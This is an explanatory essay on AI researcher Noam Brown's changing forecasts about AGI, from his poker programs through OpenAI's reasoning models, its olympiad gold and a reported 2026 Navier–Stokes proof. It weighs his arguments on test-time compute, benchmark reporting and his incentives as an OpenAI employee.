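# Noam Brown on AGI timelines and the pace of AI progress

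## 2017 to 2023: why Brown thought AGI was more than a decade away

Noam Brown is a research scientist at OpenAI and helped create its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Before working on language models, he built AI that plays games. At Carnegie Mellon University, he and Professor Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus, which in January 2017 became the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Pluribus followed in 2019 and won at six-player tables. Brown then worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, on Cicero, which appeared in 2022. According to TEDAI's conference biography *Noam Brown*, Cicero was the first AI to reach human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and can break their word. Brown moved to OpenAI in 2023.

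Since 2017 Brown has publicly predicted how soon AI will match or overtake people, and for the first six years he said it would take a long time. These forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that clearly exceeds the best people across most of it. Brown has no fixed definition of AGI. When an interviewer asked him for one in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he replied, "Everybody has their own definition for AGI." Each forecast should therefore be read with the test he had in mind at the time.

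His reasons involve two uses of computing power. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. The developer pays for pre-training once, but test-time compute costs money for every question. In an interview on the podcast No Priors, in the months between Cicero's release and his departure from Meta, Brown guessed that a leading model cost about $50 million to train and about a penny to query. He thought the cost per query was the more interesting number because of poker.

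### What poker taught him

When Brown started his doctorate in 2012, researchers in computer poker believed they had the right method and only needed to scale it up. Texas hold'em has roughly 2.5 billion different hands in its last betting round, too many to treat one by one, so programs grouped similar hands into "buckets" and computed a strategy for each bucket before play began. Adding buckets made the model bigger, much as adding parameters does for a neural network. Brown's team went from 5,000 buckets to 30,000 and then 90,000, and each year's program beat the previous year's.

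In 2015 the team's program, Claudico, played four top professionals over 80,000 hands for $120,000 in prize money. It lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands, according to Brown's 2026 Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets and the unit for win rates.) In his TED talk *AI Won't Plateau* (22 October 2024, with English subtitles on VoiceTube), Brown said Claudico had played almost a trillion hands in training, over about three months on thousands of processors, while the professionals had played perhaps 10 million in their lives. He noticed during the match that Claudico took about 10 milliseconds for every decision, however hard, while the professionals stopped to think about difficult ones, sometimes for minutes.

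So Brown measured how much thinking improved the program's play by adding a search step, which worked out a finer strategy for the hand it was playing. Twenty seconds of search helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Brown says he thought the result was a bug. He had scaled his models by a factor of 100 in three years of doctoral work, and he now considered that scaling a footnote.

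The slides place the experiment behind this figure in "a medium-sized poker game", smaller than the one professionals play, and there is no reason to expect exactly the same factor elsewhere. But the effect went in the same direction in the full game two years later. Libratus used its precomputed strategy only as a high-level blueprint (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Libratus*). A second component repeatedly recalculated a more detailed strategy during each hand, and a third, self-improving component patched the blueprint in response to how opponents behaved. The match ran for 120,000 hands over 20 days, and gamblers at first put the odds at about 4 to 1 against the program. Libratus won a combined $1.8 million at blinds of $50 and $100, with a p-value of 0.0002 (Sandholm and Brown, 2017, *Science AMA Series*). That is about 15 big blinds per hundred hands, compared with Claudico's loss of 9.1.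 Search during play doesn't explain the whole swing, since the self-improving component was also at work.

Chess and Go fitted the same pattern. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both took time to choose their moves, and without search, AlphaGo's neural network played noticeably worse than top humans. Brown estimated on No Priors that the network alone would need about 100,000 times more scale to match the version that searched. Scaling up a $50 million language model by that factor would cost $5 trillion.

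### The 2017 forecast about novels

None of this made Brown expect AGI soon. In a Reddit question session at the end of 2017, someone asked whether he worried about AGI and what AI would still be unable to do in ten years. He answered that he was more than 90% confident no AI would write a thought-provoking novel in that time, and that if one did, he would be "very afraid of AGI".

Brown recounted the exchange this way in May 2026 to the interviewer François Chaubard, in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, so the wording depends on his memory after more than eight years. The exchange does not appear in an archived Reddit session from December 2017, in which he and Sandholm answered from a shared account. When asked there about uses of the poker research in negotiations, auctions or military planning, one of the two was similarly cautious about timing, writing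 that for some of these "it could be 10 years or it could be 50".

A novel was a sensible choice because it demands coherence over hundreds of pages and something worth saying. As Brown remembers it, even a program that could write a coherent sentence was unthinkable in 2017. He was less confident by the time of the No Priors interview, where he said that AI could not yet write the next *Harry Potter* but was "maybe" five years away from doing so. Five years from that interview is 2028, just after the deadline he had set in 2017.

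In May 2026, Brown said "it's not looking great for my prediction", which comes due at the end of 2027. He thought models could probably already write thought-provoking short stories, and that the main obstacle to writing a novel was its length. The text alone runs to at least 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). He related this to the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that rates AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person, and asked when AI would be able to do what takes a human a year. He thought it was not quite there for most things.

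Brown then said that, with enough scaffolding, existing models could probably already produce a thought-provoking novel. A scaffold is software around a model that splits up a task, repeats queries and combines the answers. For a novel, it might hold the outline, hand out chapters one at a time and send drafts back for revision. He said a novel produced this way would probably not be enough for AGI, because he would want to see "a pretty light scaffold, if anything". But he admitted that in 2017 he would have accepted the scaffolded version, which matters for how to score his forecast.

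Brown's forecast and his sign of AGI are now different tests. The forecast said that no AI would write such a novel, so on a plain reading a heavily scaffolded system that wrote one would prove it wrong. The sign of AGI now excludes heavy scaffolding, although Brown told Chaubard in the same conversation that he would not move his goalposts. He has a reason for the extra condition. In June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he described harnesses, another word for scaffolds, as a crutch that better models would eventually do without. On that view, engineers deserve part of the credit for a book that needs elaborate scaffolding. But Brown added the condition after making the forecast, and there is still no agreed judge. When Chaubard asked who should find the novel thought-provoking, Brown granted the point without naming anyone. Unless an AI-written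 novel wins over a wide readership, people may well still be arguing about the result when 2028 begins.

### Why search in games did not carry over to language

Twenty seconds of thought had helped so much in poker that the obvious next step was to let language models think too. But each known method was specific to a particular kind of game.

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations from the current position and puts more effort into the promising ones. This works in Go because the board shows everything that matters. It does not work in poker because the best play in one situation depends on the strategy for the whole game, including how the player would have acted with cards they do not hold, so no situation can be solved in isolation. Brown said in MIT Technology Review's *Noam Brown* that with hidden information, "all these past techniques just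 fall apart".

The poker methods were also limited by the need to track every hand an opponent might have. Two-player hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, but in Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of 40 pieces, the number of possible arrangements approaches 40 factorial, which is too many to track.

Self-play, in which a program improves by playing copies of itself, faced a different obstacle. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a minimax strategy, which has the best possible worst-case result against any opponent. In poker that guarantees not losing on average, which is what Libratus aimed for. Brown said on Latent Space that the guarantee stops being useful outside such games. He learned this from Diplomacy, where a program trained only against itself could learn to negotiate in gibberish or settle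 on conventions about who supports whom that no human shares, and human players would then ally with each other. Cicero therefore needed to combine self-play with a model of how people behave, built from about 50,000 human games and 13 million messages.

Language is even less like Go, because a conversation or a research question has no board and usually no final score. General techniques existed by 2022, but they were weak. Researchers could prompt a model to reason step by step, which helped a surprising amount, though Brown saw it as the model replaying the kind of reasoning found in human text. They could also ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. Brown's example in his Stanford slides is Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, which improved from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems with this method. The gains flattened before 100 samples. In February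 2023, in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he still described the methods from poker and Go as "relatively domain specific" and a general method as a big open question.

### The argument he put to Sutskever

Brown had already drawn the consequence for timelines. In late 2021 he had a meal with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at that time its chief scientist, who asked when he expected AGI. Put in order, his answer went like this:

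1. More pre-training will keep making language models more capable, but the money will run out before it produces superintelligence.
2. To get further, a model must be able to turn extra thinking time into better answers on any kind of problem.
3. Nobody has a general method for that.
4. Finding one will take at least ten years.
5. So AGI is more than ten years away.

The steps come from Brown's account on Latent Space, where he says only that AGI seemed "quite far away" and that the reasoning problem would take "a long time". The two ten-year figures come from TubeGraph, a machine-written summary of a different interview, with the investment firm Redpoint. Both accounts are retrospective, but they can be checked against the interviews from early 2023, which contain the same reasoning about cost and the missing general method.

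Brown put numbers on the cost premise on No Priors, where he expected a $500 million model within a year or two. He thought a government or a very large company might spend $5 billion, but $100 billion no longer seemed realistic. That left room for about two more tenfold increases. He conceded on Latent Space that with a quadrillion dollars, pre-training alone might be enough. The weakest step in the argument is that the cost premise concerns superintelligence, whereas Sutskever had asked about AGI, and a model could in principle match people without exceeding the best of them. Brown addressed this gap by claiming that models without general reasoning would stay limited in what they could do.

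Sutskever agreed that something beyond pre-training was needed, but suggested that maybe it was "not that hard". Brown did not know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem.

Brown was wrong about how long it would take to find a general method, which he had estimated at ten years. By October or November 2023, a few months after he joined OpenAI, results from reasoning research there had convinced him that the method existed, and in 2024 the company released o1, its first reasoning model. He now says he had been "convinced incorrectly" that this would take long. He may have made this mistake partly because he treated reasoning and scale as separate problems. He has since argued that a model needs a certain level of ability before thinking longer helps it at all. The same approach would have gained almost nothing on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, just as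 a pigeon would not improve at chess by pondering for a thousand years. If so, the pre-training he considered insufficient was making the missing piece easier to find. Brown credits years of trial and error at OpenAI as well as better base models.

The rest of Brown's argument held up better. Sutskever had agreed that something besides pre-training was needed, and the reasoning models supplied it. Brown's timeline has not been proven wrong either, since ten years from late 2021 is late 2031, but he lost his main reason for expecting so long a wait.

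Before he joined OpenAI, Brown also discussed what solving reasoning "in a truly general way" could make possible. He said on No Priors that if someone did so, it did not seem crazy to him that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, within five years. He thought the proof might cost a million dollars per token and would be worth it.

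## 2024 and 2025: reasoning models shorten his timeline, and he warns against hype

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model whose answers improved the longer it worked on a question. In 2021 Brown had expected a long wait for AGI mainly because there was no general method for doing this, and one arrived less than three years later.

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. The model learned to write out its working at length before answering, in a chain of thought that OpenAI hid from users. Brown said in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, a talk at MIT, that o1 improved consistently with more compute for this training and with more compute for thinking about each question.

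When it announced o1, OpenAI reported results on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. Accuracy also rose steadily with thinking time plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size needed several times as much compute as the one before.

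Brown was at least as impressed by how the model worked as by its scores. He told Sequoia Capital that the team had long discussed how to make a model notice its own mistakes and try another approach. When they had it think for longer as a baseline, it began to do both without being designed to. His colleague Hunter Lightman had doubted that a model that only predicted the next token would ever backtrack. When Brown saw the model do these things, it became "so clear to see where things are going".

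OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after previewing o1. The new model scored about 97% on the same exam, which left little room to measure further progress there. The results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but hard to prepare for, better show that the new method was still improving fast. GPT-4o had solved about 5% of them. A version of o3 that had trained on some of the public puzzles solved 76% within the contest's spending limit, and 88% with about 172 times as much compute.

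### A shorter timeline without a new date

In an interview with Redpoint, Brown explained how all this affected his forecast. The firm recorded the interview the day before o1's full release and published it on 6 December 2024 as Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1*.

According to TubeGraph, he said there that other research questions remained open, but that none would be harder than the ones researchers had already solved. He agreed with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company basically knew what it had to do to build AGI, and said many of its researchers did too. He also expected progress to speed up in 2025.

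Brown does not seem to have replaced "more than ten years" with another number. He withdrew his reason for expecting a long wait and judged instead that the hardest problem was behind him. Such judgements are difficult, and he had got one wrong in 2021, when he overestimated how long reasoning would take by a factor of three or more. Someone who has just been too pessimistic about one research problem may well be too optimistic about the next. In his favour, he had by then seen first-hand how a problem of this kind was overcome, which most people forecasting AGI had not.

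His prediction for 2025 was easier to check, and OpenAI's gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad that July fits it. But Brown worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, so he was not relying only on public information. OpenAI announced o3 two weeks after the interview came out, and he may already have seen how well it was doing, which would make his forecast better informed but less impressive.

The agreement he described inside OpenAI did not extend far outside it. Most researchers in a survey that The Decoder covered were sceptical that language models would lead to AGI. They pointed out that current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not keep learning after training, and had nothing like a person's memory of past events. Brown's report about his colleagues is probably accurate, but people who think AGI is achievable soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to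 build it.

According to TubeGraph, Brown wanted to move away from the term AGI and preferred to talk about AI that makes people more productive. He expected people to keep an advantage in physical work for a long time, so his shorter timeline is about intellectual work. Two months earlier, he had joked to Sequoia Capital that outsiders would know OpenAI had AGI when it took down all its job listings, adding that "either the company's doing really well or really poorly".

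### Why he expected no plateau

In late 2024, news reports suggested that OpenAI and other labs were getting less than they had hoped from larger training runs. Brown still thought the limit on pre-training was its cost. According to TubeGraph, he put the cost of GPT-2 at about $50,000 and the cost of GPT-4 at hundreds of millions of dollars for some labs, so another tenfold increase or two would cost billions or tens of billions.

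Test-time compute was nowhere near such a limit. Brown compared it to pre-training in the GPT-2 era, with room to scale up a thousandfold and many easy algorithmic improvements remaining. He told Sequoia Capital that the ceiling "is a lot higher than a lot of people have appreciated", and he measured it by what people would pay. An answer to one of society's most important problems might be worth millions of dollars, and a million dollars is 100 million times the penny that a ChatGPT query cost.

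This is a good argument that progress had room to continue, but weaker evidence of how far it would go. The eight tenfold increases are in spending, and o1's published curve covered only a small part of that range. Nor can anyone spend a million dollars on every question. The argument works best for a few very valuable problems, where an expensive system might beat the best people. To match people across most intellectual work, a system has to do ordinary tasks at an ordinary price. Brown replied on Latent Space that the models were also learning to think more efficiently and so got more out of the same compute, which he called "a very underappreciated point".

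Extra thinking also helps with some problems much more than others. Brown's explanation to Sequoia Capital was that it helps when a solution is hard to find but easy to recognise. A sudoku is like this, because anyone can check a finished grid. The capital of Bhutan is not, and two years of thought will not produce it for someone who doesn't know it. (Brown admitted that he didn't.)

Critics argued that if the training depends on answers a computer can check, reasoning models will improve at mathematics and programming but not at much else. Brown said on Latent Space that he was surprised how common this view was, because OpenAI had already released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. No simple check exists for whether a report is good, yet people used the tool and liked it. He called it "an existence proof". Deep Research is evidence against the strong claim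 that these methods cannot work outside mathematics and code. But popularity is a rough measure of quality, and one successful product doesn't show how well the approach would work on other tasks, such as choosing a research direction.

He also gave a more speculative reason. He thought that very large numbers of AI models, working together for long enough, could achieve far more than any one could. He described current models as "the cavemen of AI". Prehistoric humans had the same anatomy as people today but built no semiconductors or nuclear reactors, and he credited the difference to billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years. He therefore disagreed with the common claim in AI that human intelligence occupies a narrow band, which machines will pass through quickly. OpenAI had set up a team that included Brown to work on large-scale cooperation between models.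 As of June 2025 the work was a research programme, and he had no scaling curve for it like o1's.

### His cautions, from October 2024 to June 2025

Brown was already qualifying o1's results in the Sequoia Capital interview of 2 October 2024, a few weeks after the model's release. One of OpenAI's headline results was that o1 outscored many people with doctorates on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Brown said this did not make it smarter than someone with a PhD "in every single way imaginable". A test that is a decent proxy for ability in people can mean something else when a model takes it. Speaking of his own job, Lightman said o1 was already better than he was at mathematics but worse at software engineering.

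In the same interview, Brown expected scaling to be slow. The idea behind GPT-2 was simple, but getting from there to GPT-4 still took years. He also said that longer thinking "clearly gets in diminishing returns". In theory, a computer with unlimited time could write out every possible proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, until it found the right one. In practice, thinking time is limited, so what matters is how much a model gains from it.

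His best-known caution came in January 2025, amid rumours that OpenAI had secretly made a breakthrough, which the company's own people had encouraged. Altman had written that month that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and the researcher Stephen McAleer had posted that he missed the days "when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* that the writer Gwern Branwen then argued that reasoning models could generate the data for training better ones. Branwen suggested that OpenAI might therefore have reached the point where its systems improved themselves, with o4 or o5 able to automate the rest of AI research.

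On 17 January 2025, Brown complained on X of "lots of vague AI hype". He wrote that there were good reasons for optimism but that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". He called o1 a new scaling paradigm that OpenAI was still early in scaling, and said the company had not yet achieved superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) treated his post as a direct challenge to statements from inside OpenAI, including McAleer's. Three days after Brown's post, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month, and told people to cut their expectations by a factor of 100.

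Brown's most substantial caution got much less attention. On Latent Space in June 2025, he described two problems that would arise as models went from thinking for three minutes to three hours, then three days, then three weeks. Runs would cost more, and researchers would wait longer for results. Researchers improve a model by running it, looking at the results and deciding what to try next, and they can do only some of that in parallel. A team can fit eight three-hour runs in a row into a day, but only about 17 three-week runs into a year.

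He called this "the strongest case for long timelines". It also applies outside the laboratory, and he gave drug discovery as an example. Even if an AI system quickly comes up with a drug to extend human life, people still have to wait to see whether those who take it live longer and whether it harms them. More money does not shorten that wait much.

He also argued in that interview that the analogy between AlphaGo and language models fails because most of what language models do is not a two-player zero-sum game. AlphaGo learned from human games and then gained a great deal from search, and its successors became far stronger than any person through self-play. By 2025, language models had been through something like the first two stages, and Brown understood why many people were tempted to conclude that self-play was the last step before superintelligence.

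### Whether the optimism and the caution fit together

Most of these statements are compatible. In December 2024 Brown discussed AGI and how hard the remaining problems were. In January 2025 he denied that OpenAI already had superintelligence. He had already told Redpoint that open research questions remained, so repeating this on X was not a retraction. Diminishing returns are also consistent with a high ceiling, as long as spending can still grow a lot before the returns become too small to justify it.

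Others in the field also expected AGI fairly soon without thinking that every piece was already in place. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade but said it might need one or two more breakthroughs.

Brown's statements are harder to reconcile in two places. The first is Altman's claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Brown had endorsed a version of it in December, and by January it was adding to the rumours he objected to. The claim could mean that the company had a direction it trusted, even if many problems were unsolved, or just as easily that only engineering was left. Brown seems to have meant the weaker version, but "we know how to build it" is a strange way to describe a project with plenty of open research.

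The second is the inference from how hard the remaining problems are to how long they will take. In the Redpoint interview Brown argued that the remaining problems were no harder than reasoning had been. Six months later he pointed out that progress might be slow even on problems that are not especially hard, because each experiment takes so long. The two claims are consistent, but if he was right about the experiments, the first is much weaker support for a short timeline. He presumably hoped that more efficient thinking and more parallel work would make up for the slow experiments, but in mid-2025 nobody knew whether they would.

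### What an OpenAI employee has to gain

OpenAI benefits when investors, customers and potential recruits believe that AGI is close. Barfield (2025) reports in *Startups and academics clash* that many academic researchers regarded AI companies' claims about AGI as marketing that helped justify enormous investments. Brown's timeline got shorter after he joined OpenAI, so the objection applies to him.

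Parts of his record weigh against this objection. He was already arguing for thinking time while he worked at Meta, based on poker results from years earlier, and he has said he doubted OpenAI's focus on AGI until he arrived. A research result changed his mind about timelines. He saw the evidence in late 2023, but outsiders could not test it until OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then released reasoning models of their own, which they would have had no reason to do if the method were only marketing.

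Brown also said on Latent Space that a researcher who left OpenAI for a rival before o1 was announced had thought colleagues were making too much of it. After the release, the rival reorganised its research around the same idea. Brown is the only source for this, but if it is accurate, not everyone at OpenAI was excited about o1, and the result convinced at least one outside laboratory.

His warnings about hype are weaker evidence of independence than they look. He posted before Altman, which makes it less likely that he was just following the company line. But calming people can also be good for business, since a company about to release a product does not want customers to expect AGI. NDTV's *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025) had already accused Altman of switching between humility and hype as it suited him. When AI executives began to talk less about AGI in August 2025, the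 market strategist Shay Boloor told Fortune (2025) that the change was "very healthy", because markets reward execution over vague promises of superintelligence.

The limits Brown volunteered are better evidence. A salesman would not have qualified the comparison between o1 and people with doctorates, and would have had little reason to give the best argument for long timelines on a podcast for software engineers.

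Brown's forecast depends most on his claim that the remaining problems are no harder than the ones already solved, and none of this settles it. Other laboratories could reproduce o1, but they couldn't test his judgement about research that nobody had done yet. His argument about the ceiling also suits his employer, since OpenAI sells test-time compute and would benefit from customers who paid a million dollars for an answer. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and he had made a version of it before he joined OpenAI, but it is a reason to give more weight to what the models went on to do than to how confident he sounded.

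## July 2025 to late 2026: mathematics advances faster than he forecast

In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. Contestants write full proofs for three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. The model solved five of the six problems, and three former medallists agreed on the grading of every proof. For the sixth, which no AI system solved that year, the model answered that it had not found a solution.

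Brown worked on the project with Sheryl Hsu and Alex Wei, who had developed the main technique. About two months before the contest, he offered to bet a colleague that the model would win gold. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he recalled that the colleague put the chance below one in three but declined the bet because betting against the team felt wrong. Wei had also thought gold in 2025 unlikely when he joined OpenAI. Brown was therefore more optimistic than at least some of his colleagues, and the model did win gold.

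The interviewer asked whether the team would be solving Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000, a year later. Wei called them "still very far away". He said an olympiad problem takes a brilliant student about an hour and a half and a research breakthrough about 1,500 hours, while the Millennium problems had occupied whole fields for lifetimes.

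Brown did not give a date. He agreed that models were still poor at coming up with interesting problems, but added, "I don't see any fundamental barriers that block us from getting there." He also repeated his warning about slow experiments, and said that a Stanford mathematician had been sending him the same research problem after every release of a reasoning model. The new model could not solve it either, although it now recognised that it couldn't.

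### Ten times longer each year

Talking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026, Brown estimated that the time a mathematician would need for the problems a model can solve grows about tenfold a year. Xu Chao's Chinese-language report *88 Hours Match 4,000 Years of One Person's Thinking* lists his steps. Brown supplied the first four times in the table. The years before 2025 come from counting back one step a year, and the last three rows continue the series.

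| Year | Problems | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 5 seconds |
| 2023 | MATH, school competition problems | 1 minute |
| 2024 | AIME, the exam on which OpenAI tested o1 | 10 minutes |
| 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 100 minutes |
| 2026 | Extrapolation | about 17 hours |
| 2027 | Extrapolation | about 170 hours |
| 2028 | Extrapolation | about 1,700 hours |

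Ten times 100 minutes is 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, and two more tenfold increases give about 1,700 hours. That is close to a working year and to Wei's figure for a research breakthrough. By Xu's account, Brown had expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem around then, in about 2028. In Lin Qibei's Chinese translation of the interview for InfoQ (2026), he is somewhat more cautious, having expected AI to find such a problem hard even in 2028. In both versions he was describing the expectation after the event.

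The weakest part of the extrapolation is the jump from a year of work to a Millennium Prize problem. Wei thought the remaining gap was tens or hundreds of thousands of hours of human thinking. Growing tenfold each year, the series reaches 17,000 hours in 2029 and 170,000 in 2030. It puts a solution in 2028 only if solving the problem takes about one person-year once somebody is on the right track, not counting other people's failed attempts.

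The trend also rests on only four points, whose dates are approximate. Brown said in July 2025 that laboratories were still using GSM8K as a standard test in 2024, so the three tenfold steps may have taken less than two years. Using one figure per contest also hides a lot of variation. The olympiad counts as 100 minutes, for example, although the model failed its hardest problem. Contest problems are set by people who know they have short solutions, whereas nobody knows whether an open problem has one.

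### What a single score leaves out

The series does not specify how much money a model may spend on a problem. Brown had spent part of 2026 arguing that this is a serious omission when measuring AI. In The Transcript Desk's May interview, he said single benchmark scores had made sense for GPT-2 and GPT-3 but no longer did for reasoning models. He then wrote an essay on the subject and gave a talk about it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* argues in its abstract that single scores obscure trends in both capability and safety.

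His main example was GPT-5.5. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he said that it beat GPT-5.4 by only a few percentage points on some benchmarks, so for a few hours, until they had tried it, people doubted that it was much better. Laboratories usually publish one number per benchmark when they release a model, and these numbers did not show that GPT-5.4 thought for much longer at the highest settings. With equal thinking time, GPT-5.5 was far ahead.

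For example, suppose an old model scores 80% at $10 a question and a new one scores 82% at $2. The grid would show the two-point gain but not the fivefold fall in cost.

Letting a model think until its score stops rising worked for GPT-3, which could do little more with $10 million than with $10, but is now too slow. Brown said that GPT-5.5, with a reasonable scaffold, can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks, and OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, so the next model is out before anyone has pushed the last one to its limit. "Nobody actually knows what the ceiling of capabilities are for these models," he said. He wants laboratories to plot performance against tokens, cost or time, or at least to fix a budget. Their safety policies need the same change, because most do not say how much compute a tester should use to look for dangerous abilities.

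The argument made his employer's new model look good, but outside testers have reached much the same view. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the token budget and described capability as "a curve over test-time compute". METR (2026) cites Brown's criticism in a July note on metrics. It still considers a score at a fixed budget sufficient for most purposes when performance levels off early, but less useful when performance keeps rising with the budget.

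Brown's best example came from mathematics. A few weeks before the No Priors interview, an internal OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had run its new model on some open problems out of curiosity, and Brown called the cost "dirt cheap". After the announcement, other people obtained the disproof from GPT-5.5, which was already public, by asking it to list possible approaches, picking a promising one and telling it to explore further.

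Brown concluded that a general scaffold could have done this without human help, by having GPT-5.5 list strategies and then investigate each one. He very roughly estimated the cost at $1,000 to $100,000. If he is right, anyone with that much money could have reached the result before OpenAI, but they could not have learned this from a benchmark grid.

This estimate relies partly on hindsight, because the people who steered GPT-5.5 knew that the conjecture was false and could tell which approach to pursue. A scaffold without that knowledge would have to choose the right problem and then pay for the dead ends. If it solved one open problem in a hundred and spent $100,000 on each, a success would cost $10 million. Still, Brown said that the price of such a disproof can fall by a factor of 10 or 100 with each new model, and at that rate even $10 million soon becomes affordable.

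He also privately tests each new model by having it write poker programs. Little open-source code for this exists, and he knows the pitfalls from his doctoral work. With GPT-5.2 he built a solver for the last betting round about five times faster than he could have alone, although he had to check the model's claims carefully. GPT-5.5 could build most of a solver for the full game with "gentle steering". In June 2026 he said he wouldn't be surprised if, within six months to a year, a model could do the whole thing, "basically my entire PhD thesis", in one go.

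### Navier–Stokes and the bet

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved one of the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The proof shows that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth description fails, within a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a computer-checked version in Lean.

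The system ran about 10,000 agents, copies of the model working in parallel, and used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said this was equivalent to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. That works out at about 260 tokens a minute, roughly the speed of fast speech. The comparison is based on how much text the agents produced, so a mathematician might have found the proof in far less than 4,000 years.

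Two weeks before the result, Brown bet against a researcher at a frontier laboratory who did not expect it until after 2027. Xu, who reports the story, does not give the stakes or the exact terms. If Brown took the other side, as the story implies, he had already moved his estimate to before 2028. But he admitted to Patel that he too had expected it to take longer. He also mentioned someone on the Navier–Stokes project who used to feel confident predicting AI twelve months ahead and now felt confident only about the next three.

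Others were surprised too. In June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) had reported new results that challenged AI's promise on this kind of problem and suggested "a more human path forward".

Brown's argument about test-time compute explains much of why mathematics advanced faster than he forecast. His series tracks how models do on whole exams, but OpenAI needed only one success when it ran 10,000 agents on its strongest model for almost four days and tried every open Millennium problem and a few others. A system can solve one problem from such a list long before it can be relied on to solve most problems of that difficulty.

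A rival effort helps estimate how far ahead of the trend the result came. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. If each put in 1,500 hours, the total would be 3,000 hours, a length Brown's series reaches in the autumn of 2028. This estimate is rough, because they had AI help and may not have worked full-time, but it suggests that 2028 was a reasonable reading of the trend and that the problem was solved about two years early.

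OpenAI also had a hint that a solution existed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it launched the effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been resolved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had made their breakthrough on 15 August, about a week before Brown's bet. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about the pair's work had reached the company. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer.

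Hearing a rumour that a problem has been solved helps, because you then know that a solution exists and is within reach. The 88 hours are therefore a poor measure of how fast AI makes discoveries unprompted. This changes Brown's timeline little, since two mathematicians using AI models were approaching a solution at about the same time.

### How much credit the 10,000 agents deserve

Brown works on multi-agent systems, but in Lin's translation he says he would not give them even 10% of the credit for the result. He thinks that OpenAI succeeded because it had trained a very strong general model that could work for a long time, and that multi-agent systems get too much attention because they are new and eye-catching.

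Brown told Patel that multi-agent systems reduce delay by having several copies of a model think at once, since nobody wants to wait three years for a reply. On some benchmarks, four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost, while sixteen are slightly less cost-effective. Mathematics can be divided among agents fairly well, and web research very well. Brown suspected that 10,000 agents would be little help in writing a novel, his old test for AGI.

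OpenAI gives its agents very little structure. In most multi-agent systems, a coordinator splits up the task and the agents under it cannot message each other. OpenAI's agents can send a message directly into another agent's context at any time, and they decide among themselves how to divide the work.

The 10% figure is a judgement, since OpenAI has not run a single agent on the problem for comparison and Brown said that proper tests at this scale would cost too much. It could arguably be higher. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 hours, so one agent at the same speed would need about a century to do as much thinking, though it might need far less because agents duplicate each other's work. But one copy of the new model would probably not have finished in 88 hours, and 10,000 copies of a much weaker model would probably never have finished. If the result needed both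 the better model and the many agents, no division of credit between them is quite right. Brown's view is easier to defend if he means that the better model made the problem solvable and the agents made solving it faster.

### What mathematicians have learned from the proofs

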